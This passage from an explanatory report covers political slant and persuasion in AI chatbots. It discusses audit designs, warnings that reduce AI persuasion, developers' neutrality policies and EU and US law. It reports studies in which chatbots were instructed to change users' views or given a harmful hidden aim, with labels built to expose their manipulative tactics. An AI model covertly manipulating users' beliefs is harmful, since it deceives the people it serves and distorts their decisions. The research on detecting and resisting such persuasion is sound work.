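answers in each set. If the update moves every user's answers by half a standard deviation, 64 answers are enough. If it moves them that far for only one user in ten, the average difference is 0.05 standard deviations and the auditor needs about 6,400. An auditor who already knows which users to check could again manage with 64 answers, all from that group. If the update slants answers in opposite directions for two equal groups, the effects cancel out and no number of answers will reveal them.

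The Princeton audit on CITP Blog avoided this problem by scoring answers according to each participant's own politics. Real accounts have realistic histories, but auditors can't control those histories, and recruiting the accounts' owners is expensive. Fake accounts are cheaper and easier to control, but they usually follow simple scripts that no real person would follow.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues tried to make fake accounts more realistic by having AI agents run 1,120 of them on X just after the 2024 American election. Each agent played one of 14 invented people, reading posts and deciding which to like and whom to follow. Accounts for the same invented person followed the same instructions but could show X a different age, gender or location.

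Averaged over all 14 characters, these details made almost no difference to what X showed them. They sometimes made a difference for individual characters, but the direction varied. Statistically significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, so roughly half of them could be flukes. The audit is therefore better evidence that X treats some groups differently than it is evidence of which groups are affected. A chatbot audit would also need convincing chat histories, which researchers don't yet know how to imitate reliably. In the study of 800 users, simulated users with written profiles tended to get even more varied recommendations than real people did.

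### Warnings and short lessons

People could also protect themselves if they knew what to expect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning only a few sentences long. It explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views.

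The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It worked no better when it also revealed which side the AI would argue. Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

The true reduction may not be as close to half as that interval suggests. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, which would be a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). That average also includes any change that would have happened without the AI's arguments, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the AI's actual influence. The evidence that the warning helped is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

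By contrast, warnings about biased writing assistants had no effect. Co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", Mor Naaman said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI argued against nearly everyone's existing view, so people who had read the warning could recognise that it was opposing their view and resist.

If this explanation is right, the warning should help least in the case the catalogue entry describes, where a chatbot agrees with its users and so gives them nothing to argue against. Orchinik and Rand did not test that case, except with some people near the middle of the scale whom the AI pushed further in the direction they already leaned.

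More detailed help during a conversation may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw labels that identified manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without the labels. An operator who slants a chatbot on purpose would have no reason to add such labels, so someone else, such as a web browser maker, would have to provide them.

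Longer lessons can also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a tutorial of about 15 minutes made people harder for AI to persuade, but neither their measured knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement.

The protection may not last. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites research on misinformation in which the effect of similar lessons weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. But people may stop noticing a reminder that is always on the screen. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that standard disclaimers that AI can be wrong did not substantially reduce trust, and suggests that users come to see them as part of the page.

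Distrust can also make people less receptive to accurate information. The partisan warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made ChatGPT less effective at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics, and made people less willing to support politicians using AI to gather information on policy. Orchinik and Rand's warning was less partisan, but they did not test whether it weakens accurate corrections.

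A useful warning has to help people tell good arguments from bad ones, because making them resist every argument could do more harm than good. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning halves every chatbot's influence, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. If one conversation in ten would have moved someone 8 points toward an error and the other nine would each have moved someone 8 points toward the truth, the warning prevents 4 points of harm and loses 36 points of benefit.

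### How developers' policies differ

Developers can limit a slant more directly, but they differ on what an unslanted chatbot would do. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", while OpenAI mainly pursues "objectivity". Meta says its models should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google at first restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, but has more recently moved toward presenting both sides.

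These aims can conflict. If one user asks for an essay arguing that tax cuts pay for themselves and another asks for one arguing that they don't, an even-handed chatbot would help both equally well, while an objective one would tell the first user that most academic economists reject the claim. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so a developer that removed the lean might also make its model less accurate. The neutrality tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own models can't show which aim is right, because each company tests for the kind of neutrality it has chosen.

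Refusing to give election advice avoids some of these choices. But banning endorsements doesn't remove a slant. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, yet its answers still leaned slightly. Refusals can also withhold useful information, and users may not realise that a company has chosen to restrict the subject.

A model that declines to predict an election winner can still imply one through its answers to other questions. Many of the models that Cen and colleagues tested declined to say who would win in 2024. The researchers then asked them how all voters, and each candidate's supporters, would answer exit-poll questions, and worked out which candidate's supporters each model treated as more typical of voters overall. The implied winner changed from one question to another, so these predictions weren't reliable enough to reveal a consistent lean.

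Some companies also define how manipulative a model can become before they must add safeguards. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, including restrictions on using its products for political campaigning.

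Voluntary guidance from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to Google's approach. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to manipulate or deceive people among the factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. Thresholds of this kind are better at catching a highly persuasive model than a mildly slanted one, because a chatbot that slightly favours one party in millions of answers could stay far below them.

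### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

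These conditions exclude much of what researchers have measured. A chatbot that gives accurate but one-sided arguments may not deceive anyone, and a regulator would struggle to show that moving someone's opinion by a few points caused significant harm. The second ban doesn't list political belief as a vulnerability. A system that exploits beliefs that a party's voters share would fall under it only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, such as age or poverty.

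The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers before any harm occurs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and limit four risks from the most capable models, including harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act itself requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The code's definition of harmful manipulation, quoted earlier, is a poor fit for an accidental slant.

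American federal policy targets political slant directly, but only in AI systems the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, Reuters reported that companies would have to measure political bias in models they sell to the government (cited in DiGiuseppe and Robison).

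The order covers partisan judgements that developers build in intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An accidental slant can therefore fall outside it, and so can a chatbot that a company sells only to the public. But developers often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public, and may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version.

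### Who decides what counts as neutral

Critics of neutrality rules can object that an official who decides which answers are neutral can use that power to favour one side, and that a company that wants government contracts has reason to comply. The American order, for example, singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. The evidence from China, where state-controlled media made models more favourable to the government, suggests that official influence on chatbots can also outlast any single order or administration.

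One reply is that leaving companies alone doesn't make their chatbots neutral. Metaxa and Engler argue that developers already make political choices, based on their leaders' aims and the political climate. A company that fears losing contracts or angering a president may change its chatbot without a formal rule, and outsiders might never find out. Courts, journalists and voters can at least challenge an explicit rule.

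Rules about openness are easier to justify than rules about content. A government could require companies to publish their system prompts, announce changes to their models and let independent researchers test the version the public uses, without saying which answers are acceptable. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest giving researchers anonymised or artificial user profiles, which would help them find a slant that affects only some groups. Officials could still misuse such rules, for instance by choosing which researchers get access, but they would have less control over the answers than if they defined neutrality themselves. Auditors with different politics could also test the same chatbot and publish conflicting judgements.
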